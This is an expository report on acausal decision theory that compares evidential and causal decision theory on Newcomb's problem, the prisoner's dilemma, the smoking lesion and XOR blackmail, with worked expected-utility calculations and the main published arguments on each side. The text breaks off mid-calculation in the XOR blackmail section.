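# Acausal decision theory, anthropic reasoning and open-source game theory: the main arguments, core texts and open problems

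## What makes a decision problem acausal

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. Acausal decision theory covers cases in which something the agent cares about is correlated with its choice but not caused by it. For example, a forecaster may have predicted the choice yesterday and acted on the prediction, or an exact copy of the agent may face the same options in another room. Philosophers have argued over such cases since 1969. Two related subjects bear on the argument. Anthropic reasoning concerns what an observer should conclude from her own existence and her place among other observers. Open-source game theory concerns programs that can read each other's code before they act.

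### Expected utility

An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that is outside the agent's control. An act and a state together determine an outcome. Utilities are numbers that represent the agent's preferences among outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes better. Her credence in a state is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if she performs the act. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

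The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. With the umbrella she stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has utility 5. Without it she gets utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it does not. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. This result depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If being dry and encumbered had utility 4, getting wet 2 and staying dry and unencumbered 8, she would rank the outcomes the same way, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she should leave it.

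In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o). The sum runs over the outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent does A. Much of the dispute between the rival decision theories is about how to interpret the subscript A. The walker can ignore it because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor is evidence of it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play a simple game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later gave the game its story, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each may confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both stay silent, they serve a token term. Silence is usually called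 cooperation, and confession is called defection. The wiki Arbital gives the payoffs as utilities from 0 to 3. The first number in each cell of the table below is the payoff to the player called Row, and the second is the payoff to Column.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One act strictly dominates another if it gives the agent a better outcome whatever the other player does or, in a problem without other players, whichever state holds. Defection strictly dominates cooperation here. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true for Column. A player can work this out from her own payoffs alone, without knowing how clever or selfish the other player is.

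A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only her own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A player who switches to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. From mutual cooperation, either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting, and when only one player cooperates, she can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium. They also can't both beat 2 by privately randomising between their moves, since 2 is more than the average of 3 and 0.

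An argument from dominance is safe only if the states are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who overlooks this condition. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, and concludes that he should not study. His mistake is to treat the result as independent of what he does, when studying makes passing more likely.

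### Newcomb's problem

Everyone agrees about the student, but not about a case that the physicist William Newcomb devised. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asked readers to imagine a being in whose power to predict their choices they have enormous confidence. You face a clear box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The being has already predicted your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left that box empty if it predicted two-boxing. You know all of this except what it predicted. Dollars stand in for utility.

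| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates. But one-boxing is strong evidence that the left-hand column is the actual one, and two-boxing is strong evidence for the right-hand column. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected utility when the calculation uses that evidence. The dominance principle and expected utility maximisation, which nearly always agree, conflict in this case.

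The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lays down the usual requirement that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts. Scientific American (1974) reported that many readers who wrote in about Newcomb's problem thought its states fail this test, because the probability that the million is in the box varies with what you do. The states do depend on your choice probabilistically, but they are causally independent of it, since nothing you do now can put money into the box or take it out. The student's states depend on his acts in both ways, which is why nobody defends him. Whether the two-boxer has repeated his mistake depends on which kind of independence a choice should respect, and this is what people disagree about.

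Each answer corresponds to a different reading of the subscript in P_A(o). In evidential decision theory (EDT), P_A(o) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given that the agent does A, so she should choose the act that would be the best news. In causal decision theory (CDT), it is calculated by holding fixed her credences about everything her act cannot affect, so she should choose the act that would cause the best expected outcome. If acts and states are probabilistically independent, the two readings normally give the same probability, as they do for the walker.

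### Causing, indicating and computing the same thing

Studying helps the student pass by changing what he knows, which is a causal effect. But one event can be evidence for another without causing it. Suppose you toss a coin of unknown bias and it lands heads. You now have reason to think heads more likely on the next toss, because the first toss is evidence about the coin's bias, even though it has no effect on the second.

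*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a further relation. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different design, each compute 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, though no signal passes between them. This resembles the coin example so far, but here the displays match because both calculators, if they work properly, show the answer to the same sum. If you imagine the sum coming out differently on one working calculator, you have to imagine it coming out differently on the other as well. With the coin, you can easily imagine that the first toss had landed tails by chance while the second stayed the same.

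Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. It holds between two events when they match because both result from the same computation. In their view, a good predictor is related to the chooser roughly as one calculator is to the other, because she has modelled how the chooser decides and read off the result. Errors weaken the dependence but don't eliminate it. For example, a cosmic ray may disrupt a calculator, or the predictor's model of the chooser may be slightly wrong.

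It is debatable whether this relation should carry any weight in a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory considers a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, and treats one twin's cooperation only as good evidence that the other cooperates, not as a cause of it. It also takes some work to explain what it means to suppose that the sum of 6288 and 1048 is something other than 7336, since it could not have been.

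In this report, a decision problem is acausal when the agent's credence in some state she cares about depends on which act she supposes she performs, even though none of her acts causally affects that state. The act and the state may be linked only by evidence, as in the coin example, or by a shared computation, as in the calculator example.

"Acausal" does not mean uncaused or caused backwards in time. Newcomb's predictor may have made her forecast by ordinary means, such as long study of the chooser. A predictor is also not enough to make a problem acausal. If she kept the million above a trapdoor and opened the trapdoor whenever the chooser reached for both boxes, two-boxing would cause the loss, and there would be no dispute about what to choose.

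Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, pointed out that the prediction in Newcomb's problem could come before, during or after the choice, provided that the chooser cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction. The million only has to depend on some process whose result could justify a prediction of the choice, such as the decision-making of another person in the same predicament who thinks somewhat as the chooser does. Lewis concluded that two prisoners who resemble each other each face a Newcomb problem.

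The resemblance need not be close, either. With Newcomb's sums, and value proportional to money, Lewis calculated that the two theories conflict as soon as the chooser puts the average reliability of the process above 0.5005. The threshold can be higher with other payoffs. In the table of 3, 2, 1 and 0 above, let p be a player's credence that the other will match her move, whichever move she makes. She expects 2p conditional on cooperating, and 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p conditional on defecting. Cooperating is therefore better news than defecting only if p is greater than 0.75, while defecting is the dominant choice at every value of p.

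People also call a theory "acausal", in a slightly different sense, if it allows links of this kind to count in favour of an act. CDT is not acausal in that sense, though it gives definite advice in every acausal problem described so far. Older texts use other words for the same idea. Leslie (1991) imagined a double in another half of the universe who is bound to do whatever he does, and wrote of "quasi-causing" the double's acts. Leslie could have a bird killed there just by throwing a stone in the right way here. He said that this is not true causation, but thought it just as good for getting things done.

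### Choice, location and code

How one should choose in such problems depends on what one believes about one's own location. Lewis observed that the surest way to predict someone is to build a replica of her, put it in a replica of her situation and watch what it does. The replica could be a living copy or a computer simulation. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor uses this method, and that the replica has experiences just like the original's. Someone who sees two boxes then cannot tell whether she is the original or the replica. If she is the replica, her choice will cause the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. So even a person who cares only about causal effects needs a credence about who and where she is, and ordinary facts about the world may not settle it. She could know exactly how many replicas there are and still not know whether she is one of them. Philosophers call beliefs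 of this kind self-locating, and anthropic reasoning offers competing rules for forming them.

Programs that can read each other's code give a realistic example of prediction. A deterministic program's code determines what it will do on a given input, so an opponent that can read and run the code can predict its move. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied the prisoner's dilemma by designing players of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the game describes the problems with the simplest designs. A program that always defects gets a payoff of only 1 against its own clone, and one that always cooperates gets 0 against any program built to recognise and exploit it. Programs that try to work out each other's moves before responding may loop forever and never move. A successful program must finish and score well when it plays a copy of itself.

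The programmer picks the code before play begins, and this choice causally affects the opponent's move because the opponent reads the code. Once the program is running, its output no longer causes the opponent's move, but the two are still linked because the opponent has worked through the same code. Much the same distinction applies in Newcomb's problem between a person who can prepare before the prediction and one who is already standing in front of the boxes.

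### Where the arguments appear

The oldest texts are works of academic philosophy. Nozick's essay appeared in a volume honouring the philosopher Carl Hempel, and Lewis's in the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Peer review, in which other specialists read a paper before publication, shows that an argument is competent and addresses the known objections, but not that its conclusion is true, since journals have published careful defences of both answers to Newcomb's problem. Reference works can also favour one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory states as fact that deliberation should attend to what an act causes and not to what it indicates, which evidential theorists deny.

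Work on programs that read each other's code belongs mostly to economics and computer science, and its main results are theorems. Readers can check the proofs wherever they are published. The step from a theorem to a claim about real agents deserves suspicion, because a result about programs with perfect access to each other's code may have little bearing on players who see less.

Much of the rest has never been through a journal. Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed functional decision theory, circulated their paper claiming that it does better than both older theories as a preprint, with their own institute's support. Updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, began in forum posts by Wei Dai in 2009. Readers check forum posts in public, after they appear. Under the *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introduction on the discussion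 site LessWrong, one reader corrected the spelling of a philosopher's name and another disputed a passage on how John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined utility. Such comments catch mistakes, but no author has to answer them, and no editor decides whether an objection is fatal. A reader can judge a complete argument in a forum post as she would a printed one, but a post's report of what a theorem proves or what most philosophers believe needs checking against the theorem or survey itself.

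## Evidential and causal decision theory on Newcomb's problem

EDT and CDT put different probabilities into the expected utility sum, and their formulas show exactly where the difference lies.

### The two formulas

EDT values an act by expected utility conditional on the agent's performing it. Writing A for her act, a for a particular option and o for an outcome, the formula is

V(a) = E(U | A = a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

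P stands for the agent's own credences, so the calculation takes in everything she knows when she chooses.

CDT needs a way to represent what an act would bring about. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), Lewis did this with what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She is usually unsure which one is true. If K is a dependency hypothesis and U(a, K) is the utility of doing a when K is true, then the causal expected utility of a is

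W(a) = Σ P(K) × U(a, K).

In Newcomb's problem only two hypotheses matter: the opaque box holds the million whatever the chooser does, or it is empty whatever she does.

EDT's sum can run over the same hypotheses, as V(a) = Σ P(K | a) × U(a, K), and then differs from CDT's only in the weights. CDT weights each hypothesis by the agent's unconditional credence in it, while EDT uses her credence conditional on the act. Lewis thought the unconditional credence essential, because using conditional credence would make an act's value depend on what it is evidence for as well as what it causes.

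Other causal theorists reach the same conclusion with different formulations. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, weight an outcome by the agent's credence that it would come about if she performed the act. Yudkowsky and Soares use the outcome's probability under an intervention, written P(o | do(a)). The intervention is imagined as setting the act from outside the situation, which cuts the act off from its usual causes but leaves its effects in place. One-boxing under an intervention is therefore not evidence about the chooser's character, and so not evidence about the prediction. Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) is a book-length defence of the causal approach, and Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is a book-length defence of the evidential approach.

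### What each formula gives

Suppose the chooser is 99% confident that the prediction is right, whichever act she performs. EDT gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

For an accuracy of R in place of 99%, one-boxing has the higher value when

R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000.

The right-hand side simplifies to $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000, so the condition is R > 0.5005, the threshold that Lewis gave. The threshold is low because the clear box holds little compared with the opaque one. With $10,000 in the opaque box instead of $1,000,000, it would be 0.55.

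Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. EDT still recommends taking one box at that accuracy, because the expected payoff is $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disagrees with Nozick and thinks many people would take only one box.

For CDT, let q be the chooser's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Then

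W(one box) = q × $1,000,000

W(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead at every value of q, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference to what causal decision theory recommends. A causal decision theorist can still expect to win little. If she is sure she will take both boxes and trusts a 99% accurate predictor, her q is 0.01 and she expects $11,000, the same amount an evidentialist would expect from two-boxing. But she thinks that taking one box would get her only $10,000.

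The R in EDT's formula has to be the chooser's credence about her own case. A predictor's record of 90% with other people determines R only if she has no reason to think she differs from them. Neal points out that someone who believes she is in an unusual 10% of the population can disregard a 90% record, but would find it harder to disregard one of 99.99%.

### The case for two boxes

The two-boxer can set out her argument like this:

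1. The opaque box already holds either a million dollars or nothing, and my choice cannot change which.
2. Either way, taking both boxes gets me $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If one act does better than another in every possible state, and my choice has no causal influence on the state, I should choose that act.
4. So I should take both boxes.

Evidentialists can accept the first two premises. They reject the third, because they think the states must also be probabilistically independent of the acts.

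Nozick made the argument for taking both boxes more vivid by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box from the far side. She isn't allowed to speak, but you know she would want you to take both boxes whether she sees a million dollars or nothing. It seems perverse to ignore the advice you know a better-informed friend would give.

The evidentialist agrees that if the friend could tell you what she sees, you should take both boxes. Your choice would no longer be evidence about the contents, so EDT and CDT would give the same advice. Ahmed argues, in a passage that Neal quotes, that you face different problems before and after you get such information, so different acts can be rational. Anyone who insists that the change makes no practical difference, because your causal powers are the same throughout, is assuming that only causal powers matter.

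### "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

The one-boxer's best-known argument appeals to results:

1. People who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand.
2. I have no reason to think that I am an exception.
3. So I should expect far more money if I take one box than if I take both.
4. I should choose the act on which I should expect the most money.
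5. So I should take one box.

The argument doesn't need a very accurate predictor, though greater accuracy makes it more striking. At 51% accuracy, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers average $491,000.

Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the predictor rewards irrationality, since it puts out the million only for people it expects to leave a free thousand dollars behind. The typical two-boxer's opaque box was empty before she chose, so she took all the money available, while the typical one-boxer had $1,001,000 available and took $1,000 less. Gibbard and Harper reached the same conclusion. On this view, comparing the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers is unfair because the two groups were offered different amounts, and a fair comparison would hold the contents of the box fixed.

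This explains how a rational person might end up poor, but it doesn't show that two-boxers are rational, since it assumes that one-boxers are irrational. The one-boxer's fourth premise similarly assumes the one-boxer's own theory of choice. "Expect" there means expect conditional on the act, so a causal decision theorist will accept the first three premises and reject the fourth.

Gibbard and Harper also described a variation that is awkward for evidentialists. The chooser opens the opaque box first, keeps whatever is in it and then decides whether to take the thousand as well. Evidentialists generally agree that she should take it, because she can already see what the opaque box held. But a predictor who foresees this will leave the box empty, and the million will go to people who would have left the thousand. The evidentialist can reply that her argument was only about what to expect given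 what you know, and that once the box is open, leaving the thousand is no longer evidence that you will get the million. That reply is consistent, but she can no longer use the fact that causal theorists end up poorer as an argument against them, since she too will sometimes be poorer than people she considers irrational.

### How philosophers divide

Nozick reported that people split almost evenly on the problem, and that many on each side thought the other side was just being silly. PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked professional philosophers about it in 2020, and its *Survey Results* reports that 1,071 people answered. Of these, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30.8% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or said they weren't familiar enough with it.

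Two-boxers therefore have a lead but not a majority. The question was "one box or two boxes?", with no details about how accurate the predictor is or how it works, so respondents may have had quite different predictors in mind. This matters a great deal if Neal is right that the correct answer depends on the method of prediction.

### A predictor that someone could build

Ahmed called Newcomb's problem a science-fictional situation that no real person has faced or ever will. Spencer, reviewing a collection that Ahmed edited, suggests in *Newcomb's Problem* that realistic cases might arise in monetary policy, elections and prisoner's dilemmas. Neal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, goes further and describes a predictor that someone with plenty of money and few scruples could set up with present technology.

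Neal's predictor sorts people into categories by ordinary attributes. One category might contain people under 180 cm tall who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four such two-way attributes give sixteen categories. The predictor then measures how often people in each category take one box. People often act differently when the money is real, so instead of relying on what they say they would do, it tells a sample from each category that they face a real Newcomb problem, fakes the evidence of its past success, and watches what they do. If the data don't support the accuracy it claimed, it repeats the test on new people with a lower claim until the claim and the data match.

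The predictor also has to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, which requires some randomising. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always guesses the more common choice in each category, it is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If it predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, it is right about 77% of both, which is far above 50.05%.

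A 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gives a little evidence that such prediction would work. After dozens of questions about prisoner's dilemmas, they offered 40 people a choice between a box that might hold 250 points and that box plus a second box containing 20 points. They told participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of those who took one box had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both. On those figures, EDT's formula gives an expected value of 230 points for one box and 62.5 for both. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box.

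There was no such program, and the stakes were around a dollar, so Neal doesn't count this as a genuine Newcomb problem. But Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Its accuracy on new people would probably be lower, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on.

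Getting the chooser to believe the right things is harder. Neal discusses a story in which the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she is a philosophy student. If she knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides, and both theories then tell her to take both. For EDT and CDT to conflict, her choice must still be evidence about the prediction given everything else she knows. Neal shows that it can be if she doesn't know her category, or if she knows it but has no information that distinguishes it from the others. The main threat is private knowledge, such as a clever argument she has just thought of and doubts the predictor allowed for. Neal admits that a real attempt might fail for this reason, but for his purposes it is enough that success is easy to imagine.

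### Neal's argument for taking both

Neal thinks that with a predictor of this kind you should take both boxes. He starts from the smoking lesion, a medical case in which almost everyone refuses to give up a harmless pleasure just because giving it up would be good news. He then introduces what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for a whole population. It fills everyone's opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves them all empty if most would take two.

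Suppose the participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and find the two equally likely. A participant who thinks herself typical can treat her own choice as a sample of one. By Bayes' theorem, her credence that one-boxers are the majority, given that she takes one box, is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000. But everyone in her population finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply. Neal considers voting in large elections and the prisoner's dilemma to be problems of the same kind. He thinks CDT is right to advise against both voting and cooperating, given the usual assumptions about people's motives.

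He then returns to individual prediction. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading, diet and much else, any of which might explain the predictor's success. He argues that if you knew exactly how your choice was connected with the prediction, you would clearly take both boxes. Since this holds for every possible connection, he concludes, you should also take both when you don't know which one is real. He suspects that people resist this because there are too many possible connections to picture. He points to Shafir and Tversky's finding that some people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they don't know the other player's move, even though they would defect if they knew it, whichever move it was.

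The evidentialist can answer all of this. The step from "best for every connection" to "best when the connection is unknown" uses the dominance principle again, which she rejects when her choice is evidence about which possibility is actual. Ahmed's answer to the friend behind the boxes also applies here. If Shafir and Tversky's cooperators take their own move as evidence of the other player's, EDT may recommend cooperating before they know the other player's move and defecting afterwards, so their behaviour is a mistake only if CDT is correct.

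The evidentialist can also restate the argument from riches for the impersonal problem. Suppose there are many populations of equal size, half with 80% one-boxers and half with 20%. Across all of them, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. Neal compares people within a population, but a participant who doesn't know which kind of population she belongs to may think the comparison across populations is more relevant. The causal decision theorist will reply that the participant's choice can't move her from one population to another.

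Neal's scenarios make it harder to dismiss the problem as too strange to have an answer. They may also make two-boxing feel more natural, because the causes are ordinary and the predictor is not godlike. But an evidentialist can still take one box in all of them without contradicting herself.

### Prediction by simulation

Neal doubts that a predictor could reach an accuracy like 99.99% by using categories. Someone's choice might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or whether her pencil breaks mid-calculation. To predict such things, he argues, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail. Nobody can do this now, and quantum physics rules out a perfect copy. Whether a good enough copy is possible is an open empirical question.

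He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends only on how a system processes information. The simulation would then be conscious, and the chooser would be unsure which of the two she was, as with the replica. Neal notes that Lewis and others wrote about predicting people by replica without noticing this uncertainty.

The uncertainty changes CDT's advice. Taking one box costs the chooser $1,000 if she is the real person, but it gains the real person $1,000,000 if she is the simulation. With a credence of one half in each, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

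0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500.

EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 × R, so the two theories no longer disagree. CDT's recommendation doesn't depend on R, and it holds whenever the chooser's credence that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, not just when it is one half. If she knows that the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, Neal finds that it may be best for her to choose at random.

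The result holds only if the simulated person cares whether the real one gets the money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if she didn't, since the two are so alike and she can't rule out being the real one. If she is indifferent, only the case in which she is real counts, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. One might also object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the chooser can't be sure that the boxes were filled before she chose. Neal accepts that people may define the problem to exclude this case, but says that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is then impossible.

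Either way he concludes that CDT is right wherever the problem can arise. But his advice depends on whether the predictor's model of the chooser is conscious. If detailed simulation were possible without consciousness, and the chooser knew that she was conscious, Neal would treat it like prediction by category and take both boxes, even if the predictor were just as accurate. An evidentialist would take one box in both cases, and may find it odd that a million dollars should depend on a question in the philosophy of mind. A causal decision theorist would not find this odd, because the model's choice determines whether the predictor fills the box, and the chooser could be the model only if the model is conscious.

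## Objections to evidential decision theory

EDT ranks acts by how welcome the news of performing them would be, so it can recommend an act that is a good sign but does no good. Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news". His example was Newcomb's problem, but people disagree about what to do in it, so it can't settle the matter. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right about EDT but point out that functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, for reasons that have nothing to do with news. Critics of EDT therefore need a case in which it recommends an act for its news value and nearly everyone can see that the act is pointless.

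### The smoking lesion

Brian Skyrms published the best-known proposed counterexample, the smoking lesion problem, in 1980. In it, smoking is harmless, and smokers get lung cancer more often than other people only because of a gene (a lesion in some versions). The gene makes people more likely to smoke and separately causes cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares use figures in which 99% of people with the condition get cancer, against 1% of people without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether she has the gene.

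EDT's answer depends on how strongly smoking indicates the gene. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have it, and that she thinks herself typical. Then

P(no cancer | smoke) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108

P(no cancer | abstain) = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.892

V(smoke) = 0.108 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $109,000

V(abstain) = 0.892 × $1,000,000 = $892,000.

Applied naively, EDT therefore recommends that she abstain, and it would do so even on much weaker evidence. The gene lowers her chance of escaping cancer by 98 percentage points, a loss equivalent to $980,000 for her, so EDT recommends abstaining whenever her credence that she has the gene is more than about 0.1 percentage points higher given that she smokes than given that she abstains.

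In CDT's calculation, her credence in the gene is the same whether or not she smokes. Whatever that credence is, smoking gains her $1,000 and doesn't change her chance of cancer. Almost everyone thinks CDT is right here, because abstaining would mean giving up something she enjoys without changing her genes.

The smoking case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the gene in place of the prediction, so a one-boxer seems committed to not smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares think the likeness is superficial. A causal decision theorist would sign a binding promise to take one box before the predictor made a forecast, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill that box, but would have no reason to sign a promise not to smoke. However, the promises differ in what they would cause, and EDT's formula has no separate term for causation.

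### The tickle defence

Few evidentialists defend abstaining. Their usual response is that EDT, properly applied, doesn't recommend it. Ellery Eells developed this response in the early 1980s, notably in his book *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), and Ahmed accepts it for the smoking case. It is called the tickle defence, after the urge that the agent feels before she acts:

1. The gene makes people smoke by giving them a strong desire to smoke.
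2. The agent can tell by introspection whether she has this desire.
3. If she has it, she should already think that she probably has the gene. If she lacks it, she should already think that she probably doesn't.
4. Once she has taken her desire into account, smoking or abstaining tells her nothing more about the gene.
5. So EDT agrees with CDT that she should smoke if she would enjoy it.

Suppose she notices the urge and her credence that she has the gene becomes 0.9. Smoking or abstaining doesn't change that credence, so her chance of escaping cancer is 0.108 either way. Smoking is worth $109,000 and abstaining $108,000. Smokers in general are still more likely than non-smokers to have the gene, but that statistic mostly compares people who have the urge with people who don't, and she already knows she has it.

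Eells thought that the tickle defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. In his view, the predictor must work from the chooser's beliefs and desires, which she can detect in herself, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Anyone who, like Ahmed, endorses smoking in the gene case and taking one box in Newcomb's problem needs the defence to work for the gene but fail for the predictor. It can fail for the predictor if the prediction depends on something the chooser can't find by introspection, as when she doesn't know her category in Neal's version.

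### When the defence fails

Wolfgang Schwarz examines the defence in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post on Ahmed's book. He begins with a case from Bas van Fraassen in which the gene affects whether someone who intends to smoke actually does so, rather than working through desire. The agent then can't tell from her desires whether she has the gene. Ahmed replies that her real options are to try to smoke or not to try, and that trying is not evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try, and Schwarz agrees.

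Schwarz is more doubtful that a rational agent must know what she wants. Ahmed suggests that she couldn't apply a decision rule without knowing her own utilities. But a decision theory only requires her to choose the act that is best given her beliefs and desires, and she could do this reliably without being able to say what they are. Ahmed also suggests that she would discover her desire by deliberating, as she became confident that she would smoke. Schwarz answers that if she is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and if she isn't certain, smoking is still bad news.

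Ahmed has another argument, which doesn't assume that she knows all her desires. Suppose she knows that smoking would be bad news, and that if she abstains it will be for that reason. By abstaining, she would then learn only that she acts on such considerations. She would learn nothing about her genes, so smoking wasn't bad news after all.

Schwarz constructs a case to which this argument doesn't apply. People with the gene want to smoke so badly that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, while everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent evidence that you are healthy, and EDT, applied to your actual preferences, tells you to abstain. You don't know that smoking is bad news given your own preferences, because it wouldn't be if you had the preferences that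 go with the gene. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent. It requires someone who can't tell whether she would rather die of cancer than give up cigarettes, and an evidentialist may fairly say that our intuitions about such a person are weak evidence.

A lesion could also act on the rule by which the agent turns her desires into a choice. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, discuss a case from Joyce in which a citizen has a gun aimed at a despot. A hit would be worth 10 to her, a miss −30, and holding fire 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 80% shoot and they all miss. Of the people without it, 10% shoot and they all hit. Her credence that she has the lesion, given that she shoots, is

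(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 2/3,

so V(shoot) = 2/3 × (−30) + 1/3 × 10 ≈ −16.7, and EDT tells her to hold fire. She can know exactly what she wants, which is a better life for her country, without learning anything about the lesion.

Levinstein and Soares suppose that the lesion affects which of two procedures controls the citizen. One sometimes shoots automatically, the other sometimes holds fire automatically, and otherwise both do whatever her deliberation recommends. An evidentialist can adapt Ahmed's reply to van Fraassen here. If the citizen knows that her deliberation is in control, the automatic shooters are irrelevant, her credence in the lesion stays at 0.2, and the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. If she doesn't know this, shooting is still evidence of the lesion and the tickle defence fails, but even then holding fire isn't obviously a mistake.

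Yudkowsky and Soares consider the smoking lesion "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, because it makes the agent ignorant of her own desires and gives her misleading statistics. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the gene. They prefer a problem that Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015.

### XOR blackmail

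A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. She doesn't know whether it is true. A greedy predictor, who is accurate and has a reputation for honesty, finds out and then writes to her. The letter says that its author knows whether she has termites, and has sent it if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- (i) she has no termites, and she will pay the author $1,000 when the letter arrives;
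- (ii) she has termites, and she will not pay when the letter arrives.

"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning "one or the other but not both". In the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the word "blackmail" because this isn't what people normally mean by it. The predictor didn't put the termites there and doesn't threaten to.

Assume that the predictor never errs and that the letter has arrived. If the homeowner pays, statement (i) must be the true one, so her credence in termites given that she pays is 0. If she refuses, statement (ii) must be true, and her credence is 1. Hence

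V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000,

and an evidentialist pays. A causal decision theorist with credence q in termites calculates

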